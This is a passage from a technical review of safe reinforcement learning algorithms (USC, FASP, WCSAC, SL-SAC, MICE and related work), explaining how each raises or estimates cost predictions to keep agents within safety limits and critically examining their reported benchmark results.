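The last step, which Bethell and colleagues call refinement, retrains the critic on the most uncertain samples in the batch. For each one, the algorithm finds similar stored samples and averages their costs, giving closer samples more weight. This average becomes the critic's new target. If one stored sample at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 1, the target is 0.25. A penalty prevents the critic's predictions from moving too far in one update.

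Refinement could make the critic miss a real danger, because a rare unsafe sample surrounded by safe ones gets a low target, and rare samples have high uncertainty scores. The formula also seems to average the neighbours' single-step costs, although the critic predicts cumulative cost. For the robot at its limit, the average cost of a step is 0.025, but the correct discounted prediction is 2.5. If the code follows the formula as written, refinement pulls uncertain predictions far too low.

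During training, USC also filters actions. If the predicted cost of the policy's action is above a tolerance, it adds noise to the action to produce alternatives and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. USC updates the multiplier λ using the measured cost of each episode, so inflated estimates from the critic can't raise λ directly.

### What the USC results show

The table gives the average reward and cost per episode over five runs. "Plain critic" is an ordinary safety critic, trained without raising its cost estimates. All four methods use the same DDPG settings, so the CSC column shows results for CSC's conservative critic inside a different algorithm from the original.

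| Task | Cost limit | DDPG: reward / cost | Plain critic: reward / cost | CSC: reward / cost | USC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
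| FetchReach | 5 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

USC had a lower average cost than CSC on five of the six tasks and a higher reward on four. Most of the cost differences were small compared with the spread between runs. USC exceeded the cost limit on four tasks, though by only 1% on CarGoal2.

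The abstract claims a reduction in safety violations of about 40%. In the shorter conference version, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) state that this figure comes from CarButton1 and is relative to DDPG, which ignores safety. The reduction is 37%, from an average cost of 9.50 for DDPG to 6.01 for USC. The plain critic also reduced cost by 37%, and CSC reduced it by 41%, to 5.57. The spread is 2.13 for USC and 2.63 for CSC, so the experiment doesn't show that either is safer on this task. USC earned more reward than CSC, 6.38 against 5.48.

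The gradient evidence supports the objection to CSC more directly. Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of predicted costs in CarGoal2 with the map of true costs.

| Error against the true map | Plain critic | CSC | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (mean squared error) | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and unsafe areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Entropy (sharpness of hazard boundaries) | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

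CSC had the largest gradient error, more than three times the plain critic's. USC's error was 83% lower than the plain critic's, which is the reduction the paper headlines, and 95% lower than CSC's. However, CSC was the most accurate of the three on contrast, which doesn't fit with uniformly inflated costs. The maps appear to show how predicted cost varies across the floor, while the policy update depends on how it varies between actions. A better map should help the policy, but this test doesn't measure that directly.

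Removing refinement raised the average cost on all six tasks, for example from 6.32 to 8.02 on CarButton2. So refinement seems to help keep costs down, whatever the formula does in practice. Its effect on reward was mixed. Refinement raised the reward from 0.55 to 3.92 on FetchReach but lowered it from 6.64 to 3.76 on HalfCheetah.

Bethell and colleagues also ran each trained agent ten times in deployment, where costs were much higher. With a cost limit of 5 on every task, the average cost was 20.2 for USC and 27.0 for CSC on CarGoal2, 15.9 and 7.9 on CarButton1, and 13.6 and 14.1 on CarButton2. CSC's lower cost on CarButton1 came with a lower reward, 3.96 against 6.41 for USC. The agent with the plain critic incurred no cost on CarButton2 but earned a reward of only 0.11, so it avoided danger by achieving almost nothing. Ten runs with such large spreads are too few to rank USC and CSC reliably,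 but neither method kept the average cost within the limit on any of these three tasks.

### The same push with a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't try an action to check the critic's estimate, so if the critic underestimates the cost of an action outside the data, the error can last until the policy is in use. FASP, a method from Tao, Xiong and colleagues' *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), addresses this by identifying actions that are unsafe or missing from the data and then raising their cost estimates.

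FASP starts by scoring each stored state and action by the worst discounted cost that follows within the next H steps:

F(s, a) = E[max γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)], with the maximum over 0 ≤ t < H

If the robot will hit an obstacle in ten steps and γ = 0.99, the score is 0.90, even though the current step has zero cost. Unlike Q_c, the score doesn't add up repeated collisions, so one collision and several can get the same score. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory used to identify states from which danger is unavoidable. But FASP's score is computed from recorded trajectories, so a state may get a high score because the earlier policy hit an obstacle that a better policy could have avoided.

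Next, Tao and colleagues train a conditional variational autoencoder on the stored states and actions. They sample from it and perturb the samples to create new state-action pairs. A classifier trained on the scores then picks out the pairs that are unsafe or lie outside the data.

The critics train as usual on the real dataset, but the algorithm raises cost estimates and lowers reward estimates for the selected pairs. CSC instead raises the cost estimate for actions that the policy proposes more often than they appear in the data. FASP's selection should leave estimates for familiar, safe actions mostly unchanged, as long as the classifier is right. If the classifier labels a dangerous action as safe, the algorithm makes neither adjustment for that action, and no new experience will reveal the mistake.

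Tao and colleagues tested FASP on DSRL, a standard benchmark for safe learning from fixed datasets. In their abstract, they report competitive performance across multiple tasks, with the clearest advantage over earlier methods in safety. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the stronger claim that FASP significantly improves both safety and reward.

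## Constraining the worst outcomes instead of the average: Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

A policy can meet its cost limit on average and still have some disastrous episodes, even if its critic estimates the average perfectly. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, which applies the limit to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

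The Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic paper gives an example of why limiting the average cost is not enough. An agent can move or stay still at each of two steps. Each move earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, and the limit on total cost is 1.95. If the agent moves 90% of the time, its expected cost is 1.8, which is within the limit. But it moves twice in 81% of episodes, and each of those episodes has a cost of 2, which exceeds the limit.

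### The CVaR of a normal distribution

With α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary expected cost, and a smaller α makes the constraint stricter. WCSAC treats the cumulative cost that follows an action as normally distributed, with mean Q_c and variance V_c, which gives

CVaR = Q_c(s, a) + α⁻¹ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) √V_c(s, a)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution function.

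Suppose the critic predicts a mean cost of 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and the cost limit is 25. With α = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.28 and φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) is 0.175, so the formula adds 1.75 standard deviations to the mean and the CVaR is 28.8. With α = 0.5, it adds only 0.80 standard deviations and the CVaR is 24.0. The CVaR equals the limit when α is about 0.38, so the same predictions raise the multiplier λ for smaller values of α and lower it for larger ones.

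Anyone implementing the formula should check that it uses Φ⁻¹(α) and not Φ(α). With Φ(α), the two results would be 37.2, which is far too high, and 23.1, which is too low.

If the standard deviation stays at 5, a policy that exactly meets the limit at α = 0.1 has a mean cost of 16.2, and about 4% of its episodes cost more than 25. The share rises to 21% at α = 0.5, and to half for a policy whose mean cost is 25.

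### Learning the variance

WCSAC extends SAC-Lag and trains two cost networks, one for the mean and one for the variance. The mean network learns from the usual bootstrapped target. For a single stored step, the variance target is

(c + γ Q_c(s′, a′))² − Q_c(s, a)² + γ² V_c(s′, a′)

If the mean predictions are accurate, the first two terms average to the variance from not knowing the next state and action. The last term adds the variance that remains once these are known. The policy and multiplier updates are the same as in SAC-Lag, with the CVaR in place of Q_c.

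The first two terms are a difference between two large squares, so a small error in the mean has a large effect on the variance. Suppose the mean network predicts 20 and the predicted variance of the next state is 25. If the target for the mean is also 20, the target for the standard deviation is about 4.9. It falls to 2.2 with a mean target of 19.5 and rises to 6.7 with a mean target of 20.5. With a mean target of 19.3, the variance target becomes negative, which is impossible for a real variance.

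CAL avoids this calculation because it takes its margin from the spread of an ensemble, which may be one reason it outperformed WCSAC in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

### A margin that more data does not remove

Unlike CAL's margin, which covers epistemic uncertainty and shrinks as the critics' estimates converge, WCSAC's margin covers aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcomes themselves. It remains however much data the agent collects, and the agent can reduce it only by behaving more predictably. For example, a route with a mean cost of 22 and a standard deviation of 1 has a CVaR of 23.8 at α = 0.1. WCSAC would prefer it to the route with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, despite the higher average cost.

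The margin does not correct a biased mean. If the true mean is 20 but the critic predicts 14, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 is 22.8, and λ falls because this is below the limit of 25, although the true CVaR is 28.8. If training settles at an estimated CVaR of 25 and the critic still underestimates the mean by 6, the predicted mean is 16.2 and the true mean is 22.2. The margin then keeps the average cost within the limit, but the worst tenth of outcomes have an average cost of 31.0.

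Like SAC-Lag, WCSAC has only one network for the mean cost, so it has little protection against such errors. Because the policy minimises the whole CVaR estimate, it also favours actions whose variance the critic underestimates.

### The first experiments

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on two simplified Safety Gym tasks in which a point robot must reach a goal. In one, StaticEnv, the goal and a single dangerous zone have fixed positions. The limit was 15 per episode, and each agent trained for 3 million steps. The table shows the results on StaticEnv over 300 test episodes, 100 for each of three seeds.

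| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost, worst 50% | Average cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lag met the limit on average, but its worst 30 episodes had a cost nine times the limit. Each version of WCSAC met the CVaR limit it trained with, but only the one with α = 0.1 kept the cost of its worst 10% of episodes below 15. That version had the lowest reward in the table. Still, a random policy scored −20.1, so all the trained agents had learned the task fairly well. Versions with a lower α had fewer violations during training.

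These costs are not normally distributed. The worst tenth of SAC-Lag's episodes (30 of 300) accounts for almost all of its total cost. Five episodes in which the robot stayed in the dangerous zone for all 1,000 steps would be enough to produce SAC-Lag's figure of 141.8, so the exact size of the gap between SAC-Lag and WCSAC may depend on a handful of episodes.

### When the normal approximation fails

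Even with the correct mean and standard deviation, the normal formula can be wrong about the tail. Suppose an action has a cost of 35 with probability 0.1 and about 18.3 otherwise. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 5, as before, but the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes is 35, not the 28.8 given by the formula. No distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a higher CVaR at α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, the highest possible CVaR is 25, only 1 above the formula's 24.0. Underestimation is therefore mostly a problem when α is small.

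The formula's estimate can also be far too high when bad outcomes are much rarer than α. If an action has a cost of 160 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise, the average cost over the worst half of outcomes is 3.2, but the formula gives 14.3. This may be why WCSAC with α = 0.5 stopped at a worst-half cost of 3.6 on StaticEnv, even though its limit was 15.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, replaced the normal distribution with a quantile critic. The network takes a state, an action and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and predicts a level that the cost will stay below with probability τ. For τ = 0.9, training gives nine times as much weight to a target above the prediction as to one below it, so about 10% of the targets end up above the prediction. (The loss also smooths small errors, which Yang and colleagues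 warn may bias the quantiles.) To estimate the CVaR at α = 0.1, the algorithm averages predictions for values of τ drawn between 0.9 and 1.

They compared the two critics on a toy problem in which a spy is rewarded for gathering information on missions and incurs a cost for leaving traces. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to normally distributed. In the other, spies who have gathered too little after five missions retire early, which splits the costs into two clusters. At α = 0.1, both critics produced safe policies in the first version, but only the quantile critic did in the second. The normal approximation worked in the second version for α between 0.7 and 1, but its policies became steadily less safe as α fell below 0.7.

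The next table shows results on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, after 4.5 million steps and with ten seeds. Each entry gives the average reward, the average cost and the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal critic, α = 1 | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
| Normal critic, α = 0.5 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
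| Quantile critic, α = 1 | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| Quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 17.8 / 24.5 / 30.1 | 0.5 / 26.2 / 35.1 |

With α = 1, the normal critic constrains only the mean, so WCSAC is the same as SAC-Lag. It ended at an average cost of 40.4 on PointGoal1. Lowering α to 0.5 reduced the average by only 3.2, still well over the limit. The multiplier had quickly settled at a small value, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the algorithm's cost estimate was below the limit while the real cost was above it. An underestimated mean would have this effect, and the margin added by lowering α was too small to make up for it.

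Changing the critic helped much more than changing α. The quantile critic with α = 1 has no pessimism, yet it brought the average cost on PointGoal1 down to 23.4. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and reduces overfitting, though they didn't test this. Tail pessimism did matter for the worst half of episodes, which met the limit on both tasks only with the quantile critic and α = 0.5. However, that agent earned almost no reward on CarButton1.

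Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that WCSAC can't ensure safety during training. They suggest using epistemic uncertainty for that purpose.

### A multiplier driven by measured tail costs

WCSAC updates λ with the critic's own CVaR estimate, so a critic that underestimates the tail also keeps the penalty too low. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (SL-SAC) raises this objection and takes the multiplier's signal from real episodes instead. The algorithm stores the total costs of recent episodes and updates λ with

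λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR of the stored costs − d))

Suppose eight of the last ten episodes cost 10 and two cost 60. Their mean is 20, so an ordinary multiplier would fall. SL-SAC uses α = 0.5, so it averages only the worst five episodes. That average is 30, so λ rises. The stored costs come from slightly older versions of the policy, so this average lags a little, but errors in the critic can't distort it.

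The policy update still depends on a cost critic. SL-SAC uses a single quantile critic and averages 32 predictions from the upper half of the distribution. It adds noise to the reward critics' updates but not to the cost critic's, because the noise made the cost critic less stable in tests.

The paper proves that the error in the estimated CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. The bound is 1.4δ at α = 0.5 and 3.2δ at α = 0.1, so a stricter tail constraint needs a more accurate critic. An engineer could in principle subtract this bound from the limit, but SL-SAC doesn't, on the grounds that the critic's training loss quickly becomes small. However, a small loss means only that the critic matches its own bootstrapped targets, which can also be too low.

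In tests with five seeds, SL-SAC's average cost was within the limit of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It had the lowest cost of six off-policy methods on seven tasks, counting a tie with WCSAC at zero on HalfCheetah. Some of these cost reductions have little practical value because the competing method was already well within the limit. On Ant, for example, SL-SAC had a cost of 3.6, compared with 4.6 for SAC with a PID multiplier, though it also raised the reward from 1,823 to 3,104.

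The navigation results were weaker. On PointGoal1, SL-SAC had a cost of 16.9 and a reward of 11.0, while SAC-Lag had a cost of 20.0 and a reward of 15.0. WCSAC, here with a quantile critic, had a cost of only 3.2 but a reward of 5.5.

All these costs are averages over episodes, so they don't show whether the method controlled the tail. In an ablation, lowering α reduced the average cost during training, and with α = 1 the cost often oscillated around the limit or exceeded it.

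### When the tail can be controlled

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured tail costs directly by running each trained policy for 100 episodes. They called a policy tail-safe if its ten highest-cost episodes had an average cost of 25 or less. None of the five standard algorithms they tested was tail-safe on any of three navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times this limit. On PointGoal1, CPO had an average cost of 19 but a tail cost of 139, and its reward was only 2.9.

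They then tried stronger constraints on PointGoal1. Some agents updated the multiplier with the CVaR of the last ten episodes. Others combined such a multiplier with a quantile critic, much as SL-SAC does. Two more groups tracked the remaining cost budget or predicted which states were still safe. As the penalty grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose.

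A constraint on the critic's CVaR may fail to control the tail across episodes because the critic predicts discounted costs from a given state and action, and the policy update averages those predictions over stored states. Suppose 90% of layouts always cost 10 and the other 10% always cost 110. A critic that can distinguish the layouts predicts a fixed cost for each one, so its CVaR equals the mean in every layout, and the average over layouts is 20. The worst 10% of episodes, however, cost 110. A multiplier updated from episode costs would reflect this, but the policy would still need a low-cost way to complete the difficult layouts.

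Controlling the tail was much easier on locomotion tasks. Tetteh and Fleming's own controller, OQ-SAC, penalises the average of the highest quarter of predicted cost quantiles and adds optimistic exploration adapted from the ORAC method. It was tail-safe with every seed on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and with four of five seeds on Walker2d.

The CVaR penalty was not essential to this result. A version that penalised the mean cost was also tail-safe on the two tasks where it was tested, and on Hopper it earned more reward, 1,246 against 877. SAC-Lag also became tail-safe on both tasks when its training limit was lowered to 10 or 5, though with only one seed. A low enough limit on the mean must work, because costs are never negative and so the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes is at most ten times the overall average. An overall average of 2.5 therefore guarantees a tail cost of 25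 or less.

They also ran WCSAC with a Gaussian critic, α = 0.1 and the multiplier λ fixed at 5. It was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, with rewards of 2,756 and −683 respectively. Its tail cost averaged 34.3 on Walker2d and 179.8 on Hopper. Because λ never changed, this experiment tests the Gaussian estimate of the tail but not the full primal-dual algorithm.

Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that the tail can be controlled when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes stayed within the limit, with a median reward of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were safe, though some of those earned a high reward. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing.

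This is a correlation across eight tasks, and every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task. A single-seed test varied the number of dangerous zones in PointGoal1 to separate the two factors. With one, four and eight zones, the tail cost was 41, 82 and 177, while the reward stayed near 27. Even one zone kept the tail cost above the limit. With two zones, 94% of episodes were safe, but the tail cost was 116 and the reward was −0.4.

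WCSAC's low cost in the SL-SAC experiments suggests that smaller tails may be possible on PointGoal1. Its average cost was 3.2, so its worst 10% of episodes can't have cost more than 32 on average, far below anything Tetteh and Fleming found there with stronger constraints. But the two sets of figures may not use the same scale, because the SL-SAC paper describes a cost that grows with how far the robot enters a dangerous zone, whereas Tetteh and Fleming describe a cost of 1 for each violation.

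## Adding a cost near remembered unsafe states: the MICE method

Gao and colleagues introduced Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE) alongside their measurements of underestimation in CPO and PID-Lagrangian. The algorithm stores recent unsafe states, where the agent actually incurred costs, and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. By contrast, a constraint on the worst outcomes relies on a critic that may underestimate the average cost, and an ensemble bound corrects such an error only where the critics disagree.

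### The memory and the extra cost

A state enters the memory if its real cost is above zero. To save computation, the algorithm multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix, which produces a shorter vector and roughly preserves the distances between states. Gao and colleagues call this a flashbulb memory, after people's vivid memories of shocking events.

For each new state, the algorithm finds the k nearest stored states and converts each distance l into a similarity:

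K = ξ / (l² + ξ)

Gao and colleagues use k = 10 and ξ = 0.001. The similarity is 1 for identical states and 0.5 at a distance of about 0.03. The extra cost, which they call the intrinsic cost, is the square root of the summed similarities:

c_I = √(K₁ + K₂ + … + K_k)

They adapted this formula from Never Give Up, an exploration method that rewards agents for reaching states *unlike* those they have visited.

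The cost critic then learns from the real cost plus the extra cost:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α (c + β c_I + γ Q_c(s′, a′))

Here α is the learning step size and β is the weight on the extra cost. Suppose the robot is in one of two states, neither of which has a real cost. In both cases, the critic predicts a discounted cost of 2.0 for the next state. All ten neighbours are equally far away, and β is 0.01.

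| | State near the memory | State far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to each neighbour | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to each neighbour | 0.71 | 0.004 |
| Extra cost c_I | 2.67 | 0.20 |
| Weighted extra cost βc_I | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Critic's target | 2.007 | 1.982 |

The difference between the targets is small, but bootstrapping accumulates it. The predicted cost rises by 0.49 for a route that spends its next 20 steps near remembered hazards and by 0.04 for a route that stays far away. The robot's limit on discounted cost is 2.5, so this is enough to influence which route the policy takes.

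The square root makes the extra cost fall off slowly. Except very close to the memory, doubling the distance only halves the extra cost. If the robot spends 5% of its steps near the memory and 95% far from it, the extra cost adds 0.32 to the predicted total, and well over half of that comes from the distant states. Gao and colleagues also normalise the extra cost to keep training stable, so the raw values here only illustrate its shape.

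The memory holds only the unsafe states from the previous round of data collection. At the permitted rate of 2.5%, a batch of 30,000 steps contains 750 unsafe states. The compression matters because comparing every step of the next batch with all 750 takes 22.5 million distance calculations.

### Adjusting β to the measured bias

A fixed β could make the critic too pessimistic, so the algorithm adjusts it. Let ε be the critic's latest estimate minus the true value. Gao and colleagues want to shift the next target by −αε, which raises it after an underestimate and lowers it after an overestimate. They make this shift by changing β:

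β_new = max(0, γⁿ(β − αε / c_I))

where n is the number of updates so far.

For example, suppose the critic underestimates the cost of the state near the memory by 0.5, and α is 0.1. Before the discount γⁿ is applied, β rises from 0.01 to 0.029 and the weighted extra cost rises from 0.027 to 0.077. If the critic overestimated the state's cost by 0.5 instead, β would drop to zero.

Gao and colleagues derive this rule for a single transition. If an algorithm applied it to each state separately, dividing by c_I would make the correction the same size everywhere for a given underestimate. For the distant state, the same underestimate as before would raise β to 0.26, and the weighted extra cost would again rise by 0.05. Using one β for all states makes the correction larger near remembered unsafe states, which fits the method's purpose better.

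The discount γⁿ makes the extra cost fade. If the algorithm applies the formula literally at every update and measures no bias, β falls to 58% of its starting value after ten updates, 12% after 20 and under 1% after 30. The extra cost fades even when the critic is still wrong, so after 300 updates a persistent underestimate produces only about a twentieth of the intended correction.

### Measuring bias without knowing the true cost

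The formula compares the critic's prediction with the optimal cost value, which is unknown. Gao and colleagues instead use the discounted cost that follows each state in episodes sampled with the current policy, which can move β in the wrong direction relative to the formula. Suppose the current policy has a cost of 35 per episode, the best policy has a cost of 25 and the critic predicts 30. β rises because the critic underestimates the current policy's cost, but it should fall under the formula because the critic overestimates the best policy's cost. Comparing the critic with the current policy is more useful for keeping that policy safe, but the convergence theorem concerns the optimal value.

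Sampling also adds noise to the measured bias. If episode costs vary as much as SAC-Lag's did on PointGoal1 in *SGPC*'s tests, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 4.5. If the critic underestimated the cost by 4 per episode, the measured bias would have the wrong sign nearly one time in five, and β would fall when it should rise. Averaging over 1,000 episodes, as in Gao and colleagues' bias plots, would take a million environment steps at every update.

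Rare events cause a less random error. In a batch with no serious pile-up, the sampled cost is also too low, so a critic that doesn't account for pile-ups looks accurate and β does not rise.

### The primal-dual version

MICE only changes the cost estimate, so it needs another algorithm to update the policy. Gao and colleagues pair it with PID-Lagrangian and with CPO. In the PID-Lagrangian version, the multiplier responds to

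y = J_c + (average of c + βc_I + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)) / (1 − γ)

where J_c is the current policy's expected cost and V_c(s) is the critic's predicted cost from state s. The average is over the actions of the policy being updated. A PID controller takes y − d as the violation and sets λ, which starts at 0.001. The policy update then follows the reward gradient minus λ times the gradient of the cost term. The extra cost can therefore raise the penalty and also change which actions the penalty discourages.

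Suppose the robot's expected discounted cost is 2.4, just under the limit of 2.5, and its extra costs add up to 0.32. If V_c accurately predicts the real costs alone, y is 2.72 and the controller registers a violation of 0.22, so λ responds before the robot has broken the limit.

But the critic update trains on the sum of the real and extra costs. If V_c estimates that sum accurately, it already includes the extra cost, and the average in the formula is zero for the current policy. Then y is only 2.4, and the multiplier loses its safety margin. The policy would still learn to avoid remembered hazards, because actions that lead towards them have a higher predicted cost than the alternatives. Gao and colleagues' derivation assumes a critic of real costs, so the choice of critic for V_c matters in practice.

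The other version, MICE-CPO, looks for the best policy within a small distance of the current one, using linear approximations of reward and cost. If the current policy exceeds the limit, MICE-CPO ignores reward and takes a step to reduce the combined cost. Both versions stop updating the policy on a batch once the average KL divergence exceeds 0.01. Because the new policy stays close to the old one, it visits much the same states, so the memory stays relevant.

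### What the theorems guarantee

For an update that solves the trust-region problem, Gao and colleagues prove that

J_c(new) ≤ d − I + √(2φ) γ ε_max / (1 − γ)²

Here, I is the discounted total of the weighted extra costs, and φ is the limit on the KL divergence. ε_max is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. CPO has the same bound without I, so the extra cost makes the guarantee strictly tighter.

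With Gao and colleagues' settings, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the improvement is small compared with the last term, which is about 1,400 times ε_max, as in the bound for Conservative Safety Critics. If I is 0.32, the bound is below d only when ε_max is under 0.00023. The proof also assumes exact expectations and a critic of real costs. It sums the extra cost over the old policy's states, although the theorem defines I for the new policy. MICE-PIDLag takes gradient steps without solving the constrained problem at each update, so the bound does not directly apply to it.

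According to the convergence theorem, the critic's estimates approach the optimal cost values with probability 1 if the sets of states and actions are finite, the critic keeps a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and every pair is visited infinitely often. Because γⁿ drives the extra cost to zero, the update eventually becomes an ordinary one, and the usual convergence argument applies.

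Those conditions exclude much of the original problem. A table has none of the neural network approximation error that Gao and colleagues identify as the source of the noise that causes underestimation. Visiting every state-action pair infinitely often would also mean repeatedly taking every dangerous action, which a safe agent should avoid.

### Violations and reward in the experiments

Gao and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. Four tasks used the Point and Car robots, which had to reach goals among hazards or drive around a circle without crossing its boundaries. Four MuJoCo tasks set a speed limit for simulated runners.

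The main baselines were PID-Lagrangian, CUP, Sauté and Simmer. Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations so the policy can respond to it. Simmer also changes the initial budget on a schedule during training. Both aim to avoid violations altogether.

On the navigation tasks, MICE significantly reduced violations during training and earned reward similar to or better than the baselines'. On the MuJoCo tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Sauté and Simmer were equally safe there but earned less reward. PID-Lagrangian earned more reward than MICE on HalfCheetah but exceeded the limit.

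Both PID-Lagrangian and CPO met the constraint better with MICE than without it, generally at the same or higher reward. CPO alone earned more than MICE-CPO on CarGoal1, and PID-Lagrangian alone earned more than MICE-PIDLag on Ant, but in both cases the plain algorithm exceeded the cost limit. On two harder tasks, PointButton1 and CarButton1, MICE also had fewer violations than CPO at a comparable reward. All these results are presented as learning curves, which show the direction of the improvement more clearly than its size.

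MICE learned about as fast as the baselines or faster, but 10 million steps is still a lot of data.

MICE's measured bias also approached zero, and its cost estimates were significantly higher relative to the true values than the baselines' were. Gao and colleagues credit β for this, but a safer policy also reduces the error on its own. Costs are never negative, so a critic whose predictions stay at or above zero can't underestimate by more than the true cost. When the true cost falls from 3.5 to 2.0, so does the largest possible underestimate.

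Another experiment compared MICE with a critic that takes the higher of two cost predictions, using PID-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. Taking the maximum reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. MICE had a smaller bias, fewer violations and higher reward.

### Removing or changing parts of the method

To test whether the memory matters, Gao and colleagues replaced its extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and the constant of 5 caused more violations than the constant of 3. Adding a large cost everywhere therefore does not work as well as adding it near remembered unsafe states.

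A larger constant may have been less safe because of how it enters the calculation. Gao and colleagues describe adding it to the cost value function. If the algorithm adds 5 to every V_c, the term γV_c(s′) − V_c(s) falls by 0.05, and dividing by 1 − γ lowers y by 5. The supposedly pessimistic constant would then reduce the estimated violation, unless the code centres the advantages first. It would be useful to repeat the test with small constants added to the cost of each step.

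Increasing k, the number of neighbours, made the policy safer but slowed the computation. Part of the safety gain probably comes from a larger total penalty, because the highest possible extra cost before normalisation is √k, or about 3.2 for ten neighbours and 4.5 for 20. Removing the random compression made training much slower without improving reward or safety. MICE also adapted to cost limits of 0, 15 and 25 on PointGoal1.

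Gao and colleagues did not test the full memory with a fixed β, so their experiments can't show how much the bias correction contributes or whether a small constant weight would work as well.

### New hazards and familiar ones

MICE raises its cost estimates near unsafe states the agent has already visited. An ensemble bound instead raises them where its critics' estimates differ, usually because data are scarce, so each method can miss dangers that the other would account for.

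Suppose the robot meets an obstacle that looks unlike anything in its memory. Four critics predict discounted costs of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so their mean is 2.0. CAL's bound at k = 0.5 is 2.56, just above the limit of 2.5, so the robot has a reason to stay away. A MICE critic that also predicts 2.0 adds only about 0.04 over the next 20 steps, which keeps its estimate below the limit, so the robot approaches the obstacle. The memory can help only after the robot has had a collision.

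An ensemble doesn't reliably prevent a first accident either, because all four critics might predict a cost near zero for the new obstacle. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* uses several critics to measure uncertainty, and it acknowledges that its method fails to control training costs when the critics lack data, especially early on.

When the hazard is familiar, MICE can instead do better than the ensemble. In the earlier example, four critics predict between 0.3 and 0.6, but the true cost is 2.5. Their disagreement raises the bound to only 0.51. If the robot hit this hazard repeatedly in the last batch, MICE adds 0.49 over 20 nearby steps at β = 0.01, or 1.9 if β has risen to 0.04. With the larger addition, a critic that predicts 0.45 would give an estimate of about 2.4, close to the true cost.

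This works only while the hazard remains in memory. After any batch without such a collision, the memory has no record of the hazard, and the extra cost near it largely disappears.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that deep Q-learning agents kept repeating disasters because the network stopped learning from these events once they left the replay buffer or became a tiny share of the data. Their method stores dangerous states permanently and trains a separate network to predict the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Half of that network's training examples always come from the stored states. The method then subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted probability from the Q-learning target.

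In their simplest test, an agent earns more reward the higher it climbs on a hill, but dies if it goes over the edge. The ordinary agent learned to avoid the edge and later started falling off again. All the agents with the added penalty stopped dying within 14 runs. Gao and colleagues say that MICE's memory also counters this kind of forgetting, but a memory that covers only the previous batch can't counter it for hazards that the agent no longer encounters regularly.

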